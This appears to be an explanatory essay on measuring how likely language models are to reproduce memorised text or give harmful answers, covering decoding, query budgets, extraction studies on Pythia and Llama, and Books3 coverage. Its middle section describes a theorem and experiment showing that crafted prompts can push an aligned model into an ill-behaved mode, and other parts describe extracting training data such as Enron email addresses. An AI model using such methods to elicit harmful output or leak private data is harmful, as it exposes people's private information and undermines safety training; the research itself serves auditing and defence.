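# Non-zero and robust probability that a language model produces memorised or harmful text

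## What it means to say a model can produce a text

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is; the software around it then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different outputs. Some outputs are unwelcome because they copy passages from the books, articles and private data in the model's training material, or because they give harmful answers, such as working instructions for a fraud. People say that a model "can produce" both kinds of text, but they use the phrase for probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

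The headline "model can reproduce copyrighted work" would fit both of the following reports, although the reported frequencies differ widely. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and attached 100 examples in which, it alleged, OpenAI's GPT-4 had output several paragraphs of its articles. In a motion to dismiss parts of the suit, OpenAI (2024) replied that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get them. That figure is one party's allegation and covers the whole exhibit; spread evenly, it comes to hundreds of attempts per example. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures how readily Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, continues *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word. Short passages that the model reproduces at least half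 the time, when prompted with the words just before them, cover 43.26% of the book.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on memorisation for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) give the example of "once upon a". A model trained on many fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95% and divide the other 5% among all the other tokens, including "midnight", because Poe's "The Raven" opens that way.

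The prompt is the text the model starts from. In tests for copied text, the prompt is usually a prefix, meaning the opening of a known passage. The tester checks whether the model continues with the target suffix, meaning the passage's next words.

A decoding scheme is the rule that turns the probabilities into chosen tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so "time" follows "once upon a" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature (T) can reshape them first. The model gives each token v a raw score y(v), and the software computes

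P(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σ exp(y(u)/T), summed over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values sharpen them, approaching greedy decoding as T approaches zero, and higher values flatten them. If "midnight" had all of the remaining 5% in the example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "time" from 95% to 99.7%, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to about 81%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step (40 is a common choice in this research), sets the probabilities of all others to zero and rescales those that remain to sum to 1. A text therefore has a probability of exactly zero if even one of its tokens is outside the top k at its step.

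The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Fifty tokens at 90% each give 0.9^50, about 0.5%, or one time in 194. A hundred tokens at 90% each give about 0.003%, or one time in 38,000. For a model to produce a 50-token passage half the time, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be 98.6%. Nearly every token must therefore have a probability close to 100%, which is why the *Harry Potter* figure is remarkable.

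Greedy decoding can miss a text that sampling would often produce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a training passage and the open model Pythia 12B. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of the passage's 50-token suffix. It ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and did not return to the passage. Had it chosen the correct token, every later token in the passage would have ranked first. Under top-k sampling the model produces the full suffix 16.2% of the time, but a test that checks only the greedy output records a failure to extract it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) similarly points out that if the greedy answer to a dangerous request is safe, an evaluator who checks only that answer reports zero risk, however likely a harmful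 answer is under sampling.

### Attempts and budgets

Write q for the chance that one attempt, with a stated model, prompt and decoding scheme, yields the target. Write n for the query budget, the number of independent attempts someone can make. One attempt misses with probability 1 − q, and all n miss with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

For the Pythia passage, q is 0.162, so it takes an average of 1/q, or about six, attempts to produce the passage. A user has a 65% chance of seeing it within six attempts and a 95% chance within seventeen. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 outputs from a smaller Pythia model for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed results matched the predicted ones.

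The formula assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt and settings and samples independently. Under greedy decoding, q is either 0 or 1, so repeating the prompt doesn't change the result. A determined user will rewrite the prompt between attempts, and each version has its own q. So nobody can turn "tens of thousands of attempts" into a per-attempt probability without knowing how many of them repeated the same prompt and how often each prompt worked.

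### Four things "can" may mean

The weakest claim is that the text is possible at all, which means only that q is above zero. Here, "non-zero probability" refers to this claim, which is true whether q is one half or 10^−21.

A stronger claim is that somebody has seen the model produce the text at least once. This shows that q is not zero, but gives little other information about q unless the person reporting the output also counts the failures. One success in 10,000 identical attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with any q from roughly 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. One success with no count of attempts is compatible with almost any non-zero q, and people who search for striking outputs tend to publish only their successes.

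A still stronger claim is that the model can be expected to produce the text within a realistic number of attempts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition, which requires that a fixed procedure generate the text within n attempts with near certainty and that the tester state n. If the probability per attempt is q = 10^−21, one of the paper's examples, a 95% chance of seeing the text takes about 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. For illustration, the paper treats 100,000 attempts as realistic, and a 95% chance within that many attempts requires a q of about 3 in 100,000.

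A q that is negligible for one user can matter to a chatbot's operator. A curious user may try twenty times, whereas all the users of a popular chatbot together make an enormous number of attempts every day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The operator should expect an average of one harmful output per day. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days will bring more than one and others none.

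The most demanding claim is that one should expect the text under ordinary prompts and settings. OpenAI's reply to the Times mostly disputes this claim, arguing that the newspaper had to feed the model portions of the articles it wanted back and that "normal people" do not use the products that way. A similar objection applies to the *Harry Potter* result. Its rate of one in two is high enough for any sampling budget, but each prompt was 50 tokens of the book itself, which few readers would type in. The same study also obtained a near-exact copy of the entire book from its first few words, which weakens the objection.

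In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", which they define without assuming that models have intentions. On their account, a claim of capability is incomplete unless it specifies what counts as success and the background conditions, including the sampling procedure. They also want test conditions to resemble actual use. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, draws a similar distinction with two thresholds, one close to zero that marks statistical impossibility and one that marks reliable solvability. A model that falls between them can still occasionally succeed by a lucky guess.

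"Robust probability" means that q is high enough for the text to be expected within a stated realistic budget, at a stated closeness or quality, and that q stays high under ordinary changes to the prompt and settings. It is easy to show that q is non-zero, but showing that it is robust requires testing several prompts and settings and counting the failures.

### Memorised is not the same as extracted

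Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a specific training text, and extraction means that the model reproduces that text in its output. Cooper and Grimmelmann reserve "extraction" for cases where the user intended to get the copy, and use "regurgitation" for copies produced regardless of the user's intent. The difference matters in court but does not affect how the probability is calculated, so "extraction" covers both here.

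A model memorises text during training, and the text stays memorised until someone changes the weights. Extraction also depends on the prompt and the decoding scheme. At a high enough temperature, the output is noise with no trace of the memorised passage, even though the weights have not changed. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the situation to a jukebox that plays the chosen record half the time and otherwise takes the coin and plays nothing, and it would be absurd to deny that such a jukebox contains the record.

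So a q far too small to matter in practice can still be good evidence of memorisation if it is much larger than the q of comparable text the model never saw. In their 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Passages that the model would produce word for word within 100,000 attempts cover 12.3% of the book. A lawyer arguing that the model itself contains a copy might use the larger figure, but the smaller one is more relevant to what users will receive.

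A model's output can also match a training text without any extraction. If a user pastes a paragraph into the prompt and asks a capable model to repeat it, q will be close to one whether or not the paragraph was in the training data.

### One string or a whole class

A test for memorised text counts outputs that match a single string, either exactly or near-verbatim, meaning within a stated number of edits. A test for harmful answers counts any output that gives usable instructions, however they are worded. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) calls two sequences lexically equivalent if they use exactly the same symbols, and semantically equivalent if they mean the same thing. The test for memorised text requires something close to lexical equivalence, while the test for harm is looser even than semantic equivalence, because two quite different sets of instructions may both work.

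For a class of outputs, q is a sum. Angell and colleagues define the risk of a query as the probability that a judge, meaning a person or program that labels outputs, marks the model's answer as harmful. Written out, with h(x) = 1 if the judge marks output x as harmful and 0 otherwise,

q = Σ P(x | prompt) · h(x), summed over all possible outputs x.

Each term in this sum may be tiny. A 200-token answer whose tokens average 90% probability has a total probability below one in a billion, so that exact wording is unlikely to appear twice. But a harmful answer can be worded in so many ways that a model could comply with a dangerous request half the time without ever repeating itself. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the tiny probability of one particular harmful answer as reassurance.

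The two cases need different evidence. For a fixed string, anyone who has the model's weights can compute q directly, without sampling. Nobody can list all the harmful answers to a question, so researchers have to estimate q from samples, and the judge's errors affect the estimate. A target string is either reproduced or not, up to the allowed edits, but an answer can read as harmful and still be useless because its instructions are wrong.

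### Why a rate needs a standard of success

Fidelity is how well an output matches what someone claims for it, in closeness and length for memorised text and in correctness and usefulness for harmful answers. A rate means little until the standard of fidelity is fixed, because loosening the standard never lowers q and often raises it a great deal. If each token has a 90% chance of being correct, a model is almost 200 times as likely to reproduce 50 tokens as 100. An exact-match rule can also be too strict. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the greedy output copies two full sentences of an encyclopaedia entry on a venomous sea snail, but fails an exact match because it then begins a section headed "Description" where the original has "Distribution". The standard for harmful answers is adjustable too. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25,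 and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 could only have given the same rates or higher ones.

Giving a standard of success without a rate is just as uninformative, since a perfect copy of a page might be one output in ten or one in 10^21. Cooper and Grimmelmann recommend specifying the type of input, the type of output and the probability in any claim about copied output. For the *Harry Potter* measurement, such a claim would be that Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with 50 tokens of the book and using top-k sampling at k = 40 and T = 1, outputs the next 50 tokens verbatim at least half the time for passages that cover 43.26% of the text.

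## The argument that any text is possible

A language model could produce any text, which follows from the softmax function, the formula given earlier for turning raw scores into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step, however badly it fits. The probability of a text is a product of finitely many of these probabilities, so it is also positive. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary at a temperature above zero, q is above zero for every text within the length limit, after every prompt.

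The argument that any text is possible applies to a sonnet, a stranger's bank details or a page of gibberish. It also applies to an untrained model with random weights, so a non-zero probability q of producing a text is not evidence that the model has learned anything about that text.

Training also discourages probabilities very close to zero. As Hewitt, Manning and Liang explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), a model's loss on each word that actually comes next is −log P, which grows without limit as P approaches zero. They describe a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, which puts a little probability on every word. In this idealised picture, a bizarre text has a non-zero q because of the smoothing.

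### When the probability is exactly zero

Sampling from the whole vocabulary tends to spoil long texts, because the model eventually picks an absurd word that throws off what follows. Many decoding schemes therefore exclude the least probable tokens at each step, as top-k sampling does. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document opens with "Donald". Top-p sampling at p = 0.95 then removes every other word, so the model can't begin a document with "Donald Duck".

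If decoding excludes even one token of the target, q is zero for the whole target, and no number of queries will produce it. With k = 40 and the 32,000-token vocabulary of the first Llama models, top-k sampling excludes 31,960 tokens at each step. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues often found suffixes whose probability stayed at zero no matter how much of the preceding text they supplied, up to 800 tokens. These zeros apply only to the prompts and decoding scheme tested. A different prompt might bring the missing token into the top 40.

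The same study gives another reason why some texts are out of reach, but it is less convincing. If every token had a probability of 1/32,000, a 71-token text would have a probability of about 1.4 × 10^−320, and with a 72nd token the number would become too small for standard computer arithmetic, which rounds it to zero. But the sampling software never multiplies these probabilities together. It draws one token at a time, so the rounding affects the calculated q and leaves the text as possible as before. (Adding logarithms avoids the problem.)

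The source of the randomness sets a more serious limit. As Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, computers generate "random" choices by a deterministic process that starts from an arbitrary number, the seed. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so a program that starts from a new seed each time can give at most that many different answers to a prompt, out of roughly 10^225 possible texts of 50 tokens. Many programs that run a language model therefore cannot produce every text, even though every text is possible under the mathematical model. This hardly matters in practice, because almost all the texts ruled out are ones that nobody would ever have seen.

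### The monkey at the typewriter

People often illustrate the argument with a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random and, given enough time, types the works of Shakespeare. The image goes back at least to the mathematician Émile Borel in 1913. *Infinity in computable probability* (2011) gives a formal version. On a keyboard with |A| keys, a monkey types a given text of w characters with probability (1/|A|)^w, and the chance that at least one of m monkeys succeeds is 1 − (1 − |A|^−w)^m. The same formula applies to a query budget, with attempts in place of monkeys. The chance approaches 1 as m grows, but the paper also quotes an earlier judgement that the probability is "zero in any operational sense".

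The same calculation for tokens shows why. If each of 32,000 tokens is equally likely, a given 50-token text has

q = 32,000^−50 ≈ 10^−225.

If a trillion computers had each made a trillion attempts per second since the universe began, the chance that any of them had produced the text would be about 2 × 10^−184.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model counts as a copy of a text only if its probability of producing that text is high enough to rule out coincidence. The US Copyright Act defines a copy partly as something from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", and one could read "can" as covering any non-zero probability. They reply that a program producing random tokens would then be a copy of every book ever written. A monkey at a typewriter could also produce *A Tale of Two Cities*, although neither the monkey nor the typewriter has memorised it.

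The comparison fails when others use it to suggest that a model's copies are flukes. The monkey is equally likely to hit any key, whatever it has typed so far, whereas a trained model's probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of only 10%, it would produce a 50-token passage with q = 10^−50, which is too small to matter in practice but 10^175 times the monkey's chance. Cooper and colleagues note that a user could make a model behave like the monkey by setting an enormous temperature, but nobody uses models that way.

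Training can also make a text less likely than the monkey would. Probabilities sum to 1, so making some texts far more likely must make others less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the highest and lowest raw scores differ by at most 20 at every step. At T = 1, softmax then gives each token a probability of at least e^−20/32,000, and any 50-token text a q of at least about 10^−660. This lower bound is far weaker than the monkey's 10^−225, so knowing only that q is positive is even less informative for a trained model than for the monkey.

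A language model gives ordinary fluent prose a higher probability than random typing would, whether or not it has seen the text before, so exceeding that probability is also too easy a test of memorisation. The useful baseline is the probability the model gives to comparable unseen text.

### From a small probability to a likely answer

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the New York Times's evidence by imagining a toothpick on which one could find any message, including that day's lead article, by measuring it at exactly the right point, a choice he called "a prompt". Although he was joking, a text with a tiny q under one prompt might have a large q under another.

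Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theorem to this effect for harmful behaviour. It concerns aligned models, which have had further training to make them helpful and harmless. For a given kind of behaviour, they assume every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). They then consider the expected score of the model's next sentence after a given prompt.

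They make two main assumptions. The first is that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component with a weight α above zero and P₊ is a well-behaved one. Splitting a distribution in two is always possible, for instance by the sources of the training text. But the theorem also requires that P₋ behave badly after every possible prompt, with an expected score no higher than some negative number γ.

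The second assumption is that the components remain distinguishable. If someone generates text from P₋ sentence by sentence, the logarithm of P₋(next sentence)/P₊(next sentence) must average more than some positive number β, however long the text has become.

Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. Since no sentence scores below −1, the next sentence must then have a negative score with probability greater than |γ| − ε. If γ is −0.9 and ε is 0.1, that probability is above 80%. If γ is only −0.2, the theorem guarantees just over 10%.

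The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. A prompt s changes the odds that the model continues as P₋ would rather than as P₊ would:

odds after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by a geometric average of at least e^β. Some prompt must raise the odds by at least the average factor, so a prompt with the required effect exists. Once the odds are high enough, the model continues almost exactly as P₋ would, and P₋ behaves badly by assumption.

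Because the growth is exponential, a very small α offers little protection. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of about five sentences. Reducing α to one in a billion billion raises the length only to nine. Choosing the best-behaved of several sampled answers doesn't help much, since 1,000 samples increase the bound by log(1,000)/β, or 1.4 sentences. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, is more of an obstacle, because the length that the theory guarantees to be sufficient then grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

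### How much the assumptions carry

The main finding, according to slides for a talk on *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, is that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". The theorem is narrower, and a monkey typing at random is a counterexample to the broad version. It gives every harmful text a non-zero probability, but no prompt can raise that probability because the monkey ignores prompts. Making harmful text likely requires a bad component that responds to prompts and keeps a fixed share of the mixture, and softmax guarantees neither property. In the version published at ICML, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) leave the question of how far real models decompose in this way to future work.

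Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an aligned model from Meta. Nobody knows how to isolate a model's ill-behaved component, so they trained a copy of the model to express disagreeable attitudes and used it to stand in for that component, P₋. When they prompted the original model with text sampled from the copy, its answers turned disagreeable within a few sentences. This was close to the three sentences they had estimated by fitting their formula to the model's probabilities. Meta's default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

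This is decent evidence that prompts can shift a model between modes of behaviour roughly as the theory describes. However, the behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express in one sentence, and the theorem covers only the next sentence. Neither the tests nor the theorem shows that a prompt can make a model likely to give a long, correct and usable set of dangerous instructions, which requires much higher fidelity.

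More surprisingly, the estimated β in the experiments was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before alignment. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, and so easier to trigger. In their formula, the odds become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. If alignment made unprompted bad behaviour a million times rarer, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a billion, but raised β from 1 to 5, the required length would still fall from about seven sentences to four.

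*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning from the training data. It proves a bound on how much worse a model can perform on new text than on its training examples. The paper concludes that, if its framework is valid, a model that has learned its training data well will inevitably be susceptible to generating the harmful behaviour in that data. This is a better reason to expect harmful output than the fact that softmax gives every token a non-zero probability, because it depends on what the model has learned. However, it doesn't establish how often a model would produce harmful output.

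### Some prompt or ordinary prompts

The theorem shows that some prompt makes the behaviour likely. It doesn't follow that the behaviour has robust probability, which would mean that it is likely for most ordinary prompts.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that, under a further assumption limiting how much the likelihood ratio varies, most sufficiently long prompts drawn at random from P₋, the ill-behaved component, will work. With their estimates for Llama 2, six sentences should be enough at least nine times in ten. But an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, is probably no more typical of P₋ than of P₊, so it leaves the odds near α/(1 − α) or lowers them.

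The risk to a randomly chosen user is the average of q over the prompts that people actually send. A prompt that makes harm certain, but that only one user in a trillion would type, adds 10^−12 to this average. An attacker can choose the prompt and needs only one that works, but has to find it. There are about 10^450 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the method in the proof requires sampling from P₋, which nobody can do directly. The Llama test suggests that a substitute for P₋ can be good enough, at least for someone with the model's weights.

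The theorem shows that a prompt exists for each behaviour and each model, but it may be a different prompt each time. It doesn't follow that a single prompt produces every behaviour, or that a prompt found on an open model will work on a commercial one.

The claim that some prompt makes a text likely is even weaker for memorised text, because the prompt can contain the passage and ask the model to repeat it. A claim about copying therefore has to restrict the prompts, for example to the words that precede the passage in the book. In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues treat their persistent zeros as evidence against Cowen's toothpick argument. The zeros are evidence against it for prompts of this kind, but they don't show that no prompt would produce those passages.

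Theory can settle whether a text is possible. A developer who samples from the whole vocabulary can't rely on the model's probabilities alone to make a text impossible. If top-k sampling excludes one of the target's tokens, the text is impossible for that prompt, which no amount of sampling could show as conclusively. When a text is possible, theory leaves q almost entirely open. The theorem on harmful behaviour narrows the range only if α, β and γ are already known, and those have to be measured.

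## Exact probabilities computed from open models

When q for a known passage is small, computing it from the model's weights is far more practical than estimating it by sampling. If q is one in 100,000, a tester would have to generate about ten million outputs to estimate it to within roughly 10%, but could calculate it exactly by running the passage through the model once.

### Scoring a passage instead of sampling it

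To compute q, the tester gives the model the prefix and the target suffix together. At each position, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given the passage's real tokens up to that point. Using the real tokens instead of ones the model chose is called teacher forcing. Most language models can process all the positions in parallel, so one pass gives all 50 distributions for a 50-token suffix.

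The tester then applies the decoding scheme to each distribution and looks up the resulting probability of the token that really comes next in the passage. If the scheme has excluded any of these tokens, q is zero. Otherwise the tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

log q = Σ log P(zₜ | prefix, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), summed over the suffix's tokens z₁, z₂ and so on.

For the Pythia 12B passage that greedy decoding missed, the token log-probabilities sum to about −1.82, so the probability of generating it is e^−1.82, or about 16.2%. The calculation can ignore other outputs because an output with even one different token doesn't count as a match.

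Hayes and colleagues point out that a tester who keeps the probability of each token from one pass can move the boundary between prefix and suffix, or try another decoding scheme, without running the model again. They also suggest using the method for harmful text, although it would give the probability of only one wording of an answer.

### How many attempts a given chance requires

Hayes and colleagues introduced this way of measuring memorisation in 2024. The usual test at the time, called discoverable extraction, gave a yes-or-no answer. The tester prompted the model with a prefix from its training data, decoded greedily and checked whether the output matched the suffix. Developers reported results from this test when they released models such as Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

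The 2024 paper replaces this with (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A training passage meets the definition if n independent attempts, each prompted with the passage's prefix, have a probability of at least p of reproducing its suffix exactly at least once. The tester chooses p, which is different from q and unrelated to the p in top-p sampling.

The number of attempts follows from the query-budget formula. The definition requires

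1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, or equivalently (1 − q)^n ≤ 1 − p.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − q) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − q) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

With q = 16.2% and p = 95%, the right-hand side is 16.95, which rounds up to the 17 attempts mentioned earlier. With q = 0.1%, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes 2,995. When q is small, an even chance takes about 0.7/q attempts, a 95% chance about 3/q and a 99.9% chance about 7/q.

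Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p. A developer may not mind if a model readily repeats stock phrases, but may object to a private phone number that appears once in thousands of attempts. As one option, they suggest setting n to the largest number of queries an attacker could make, which a provider can limit by restricting how often each user may query the model.

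### The Enron experiment

Hayes and colleagues measured how much the old test missed using 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of an energy company's correspondence. The emails are part of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and the decoding scheme was top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1.

Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. Under sampling with unlimited attempts, the maximum rates were 9.04% and 16.07%.

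These maximum rates count every suffix with a non-zero q, however small. For Pythia 2.8B, 904 of the 10,000 suffixes qualify, which gives the maximum of 9.04%. The rest contain at least one token outside the top 40, so their q is zero. If the experiment had sampled from the whole vocabulary, every suffix would have had a non-zero q and the maximum would have been 100%. With 500,000 attempts per passage and p = 90%, the rate is 4.4%. About half of the 904 passages would therefore need more than 500,000 attempts each to reach a 90% chance of extraction, so their probability is too low to call robust.

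Greedy decoding still understates the risk from users who sample many times, because it misses passages like the Pythia 12B one that they could extract.

When few attempts are allowed per passage, the greedy rate instead overstates how much sampling would extract. Suppose each of a suffix's 50 tokens is the most likely next token, with a probability of 60%. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, but sampling would do so about once in 120 billion attempts. For Pythia 2.8B, the extraction rate under sampling reaches the greedy rate only after about 17 attempts per passage at p = 50%, or about 169 at p = 99.9%. With fewer than ten attempts and a high p, the rate under sampling is close to zero.

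Putting the values for either crossover point into the formula gives a q of about 4%, even though the two points look very different. The share of passages with a q of at least 4% is therefore about 1.3%, the same as the greedy rate. A distribution of q across passages would show this directly and let a reader work out the extraction rate for any budget.

The greedy test can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same dataset, but GPT-Neo has the higher extraction rate under sampling at every budget Hayes and colleagues compared. The greedy rate also underestimates extraction under sampling by a wider margin as models get larger and as a passage appears more often in the training data, which is when memorisation is most common.

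The rates are specific to these emails, and those for Wikipedia passages were lower. They also depend on small technical choices. When Cooper and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, they found that the original code had left out the special token that marks the start of a text. Adding it raised the maximum rate for Pythia 1B from 5.27% to 5.52% and lowered the greedy rate from 0.76% to 0.74%. The calculated q is exact only for the input and settings used.

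### Later uses of the method

Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, describe an auditing toolkit from Meta that includes the method alongside other privacy tests. They tested the method on Pythia 12B with their own sample of 10,000 Enron emails. The greedy rate was 4.5%, compared with 3.07% in the original experiment. Under top-k sampling, 6.8% of the suffixes had a q above 1%, and 1.4% had a q above 50%.

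Melis and colleagues caution that they may have filtered and sampled the emails differently from the 2024 paper, which doesn't fully describe those steps. Any extraction rate has this weakness, because the share of passages above a threshold depends on which passages the tester selects, even if the tester computes q exactly for each one.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to diffusion language models, which begin with blanks and can fill in several at a time, in an order that varies between runs. The probability of a suffix depends on that order, so a single pass no longer gives q. Luo, Yu and colleagues estimate q by averaging over many randomly chosen patterns for filling in the blanks. For 200 passages, averages over 1,024 patterns agreed closely with the success rates in 100,000 generated outputs.

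They then compared a diffusion model with an ordinary model of the same size, 1.1 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Both received 3,000 prompts, each containing the text before an email address in the Enron archive. Within 10,000 attempts, 213 addresses had at least an even chance of being extracted from the ordinary model, and 139 had a 99% chance. For the diffusion model, filling in one token at a time, the numbers were 16 and 7. By the formula, an even chance within 10,000 attempts requires a q of only about 7 in 100,000, so most of these addresses could still be very unlikely to appear in any one output.

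### From an average to a single book

A rate for a whole dataset is a poor guide to any particular work in it. Cooper and colleagues therefore used the method to test 14 open models on 200 whole books. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used to train models. The researchers drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

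They slide a 100-token window through a book from the beginning, ten characters at a time, and at each position compute q for the last 50 tokens given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so it yields roughly 27,000 windows. The windows overlap because outsiders usually don't know how a developer divided a book into training sequences, and because a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another.

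A window counts as extracted if q is at least 0.1%, a threshold the researchers checked against books the models had never seen. A 50-token suffix reaches this threshold only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 87.1%. They then calculate coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie inside at least one suffix whose q meets a chosen threshold.

Cooper and colleagues' results for two books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, show how much coverage varies. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Both books are in Books3, which all three models were trained on.

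| Model | Book | q ≥ 1% | q ≥ 10% | q ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

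A user would need at most 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a given suffix at the 1% threshold, 29 at the 10% threshold and five at the 50% threshold.

The researchers also measured the average across Books3 by taking ten random passages from each of 4,000 random books, and repeated this twice with new samples. With Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6% of the passages reached the 0.1% threshold, the highest rate among the 13 models in this comparison. By contrast, passages that reach the same threshold with this model cover about 96% of *Harry Potter* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

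The average doesn't reveal such books because each contributes so little to it. A single book supplies ten of the 40,000 passages, so memorising it completely would raise the average by only 0.025 percentage points. A model that had memorised 24 of the 4,000 books in full and nothing from the others would have an average of 0.6%, the same as a model that had memorised 0.6% of every book.

Memorisation is very uneven across books. With Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books have a coverage below 2%, but many exceed 10%. *The Alchemist*, one of the books drawn at random, has a coverage of 49.1%. Its coverage is 3.9% with DeepSeek 67B and 5.8% with Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from other developers.

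Companies defending copyright suits have used low average rates to argue that memorisation is a rare "bug". The averages support the claim that a model is unlikely to reproduce a randomly chosen training passage. But neither they nor the result for *Harry Potter* helps in deciding whether a model has memorised the book a particular author is suing over.

### How far the results depend on the settings

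Raising the threshold from 1% to 50% roughly halves the coverage of *Harry Potter* for Llama 3.1 70B, but cuts it by more than four-fifths for Llama 1 65B. The ratio of the newer model's coverage to the older one's therefore rises from about 3.6 to almost ten. The difference in coverage between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* is large for both models at every threshold.

Coverage can be higher than the share of prompts that reach the threshold, because a character counts as covered if even one of the suffixes containing it does. Assuming about four characters per token, a 50-token suffix spans about 200 characters, so each character falls inside about 20 overlapping suffixes. A coverage of 43.26% at the 50% threshold therefore doesn't mean that 43.26% of the prompts tested would produce their suffixes at least half the time.

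High coverage also does not mean that the model would reproduce the text intact. If ten consecutive passages each have a q of 50%, and a user makes one attempt at each with the correct prefix, all ten will be correct only about once in 1,000 tries. The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* mentioned earlier required a different procedure.

The length of the prefix can matter more than the threshold. Cooper and colleagues tried prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens on several books. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A longer prefix gives the model more information about which text to continue, which can raise q for text already in its weights.

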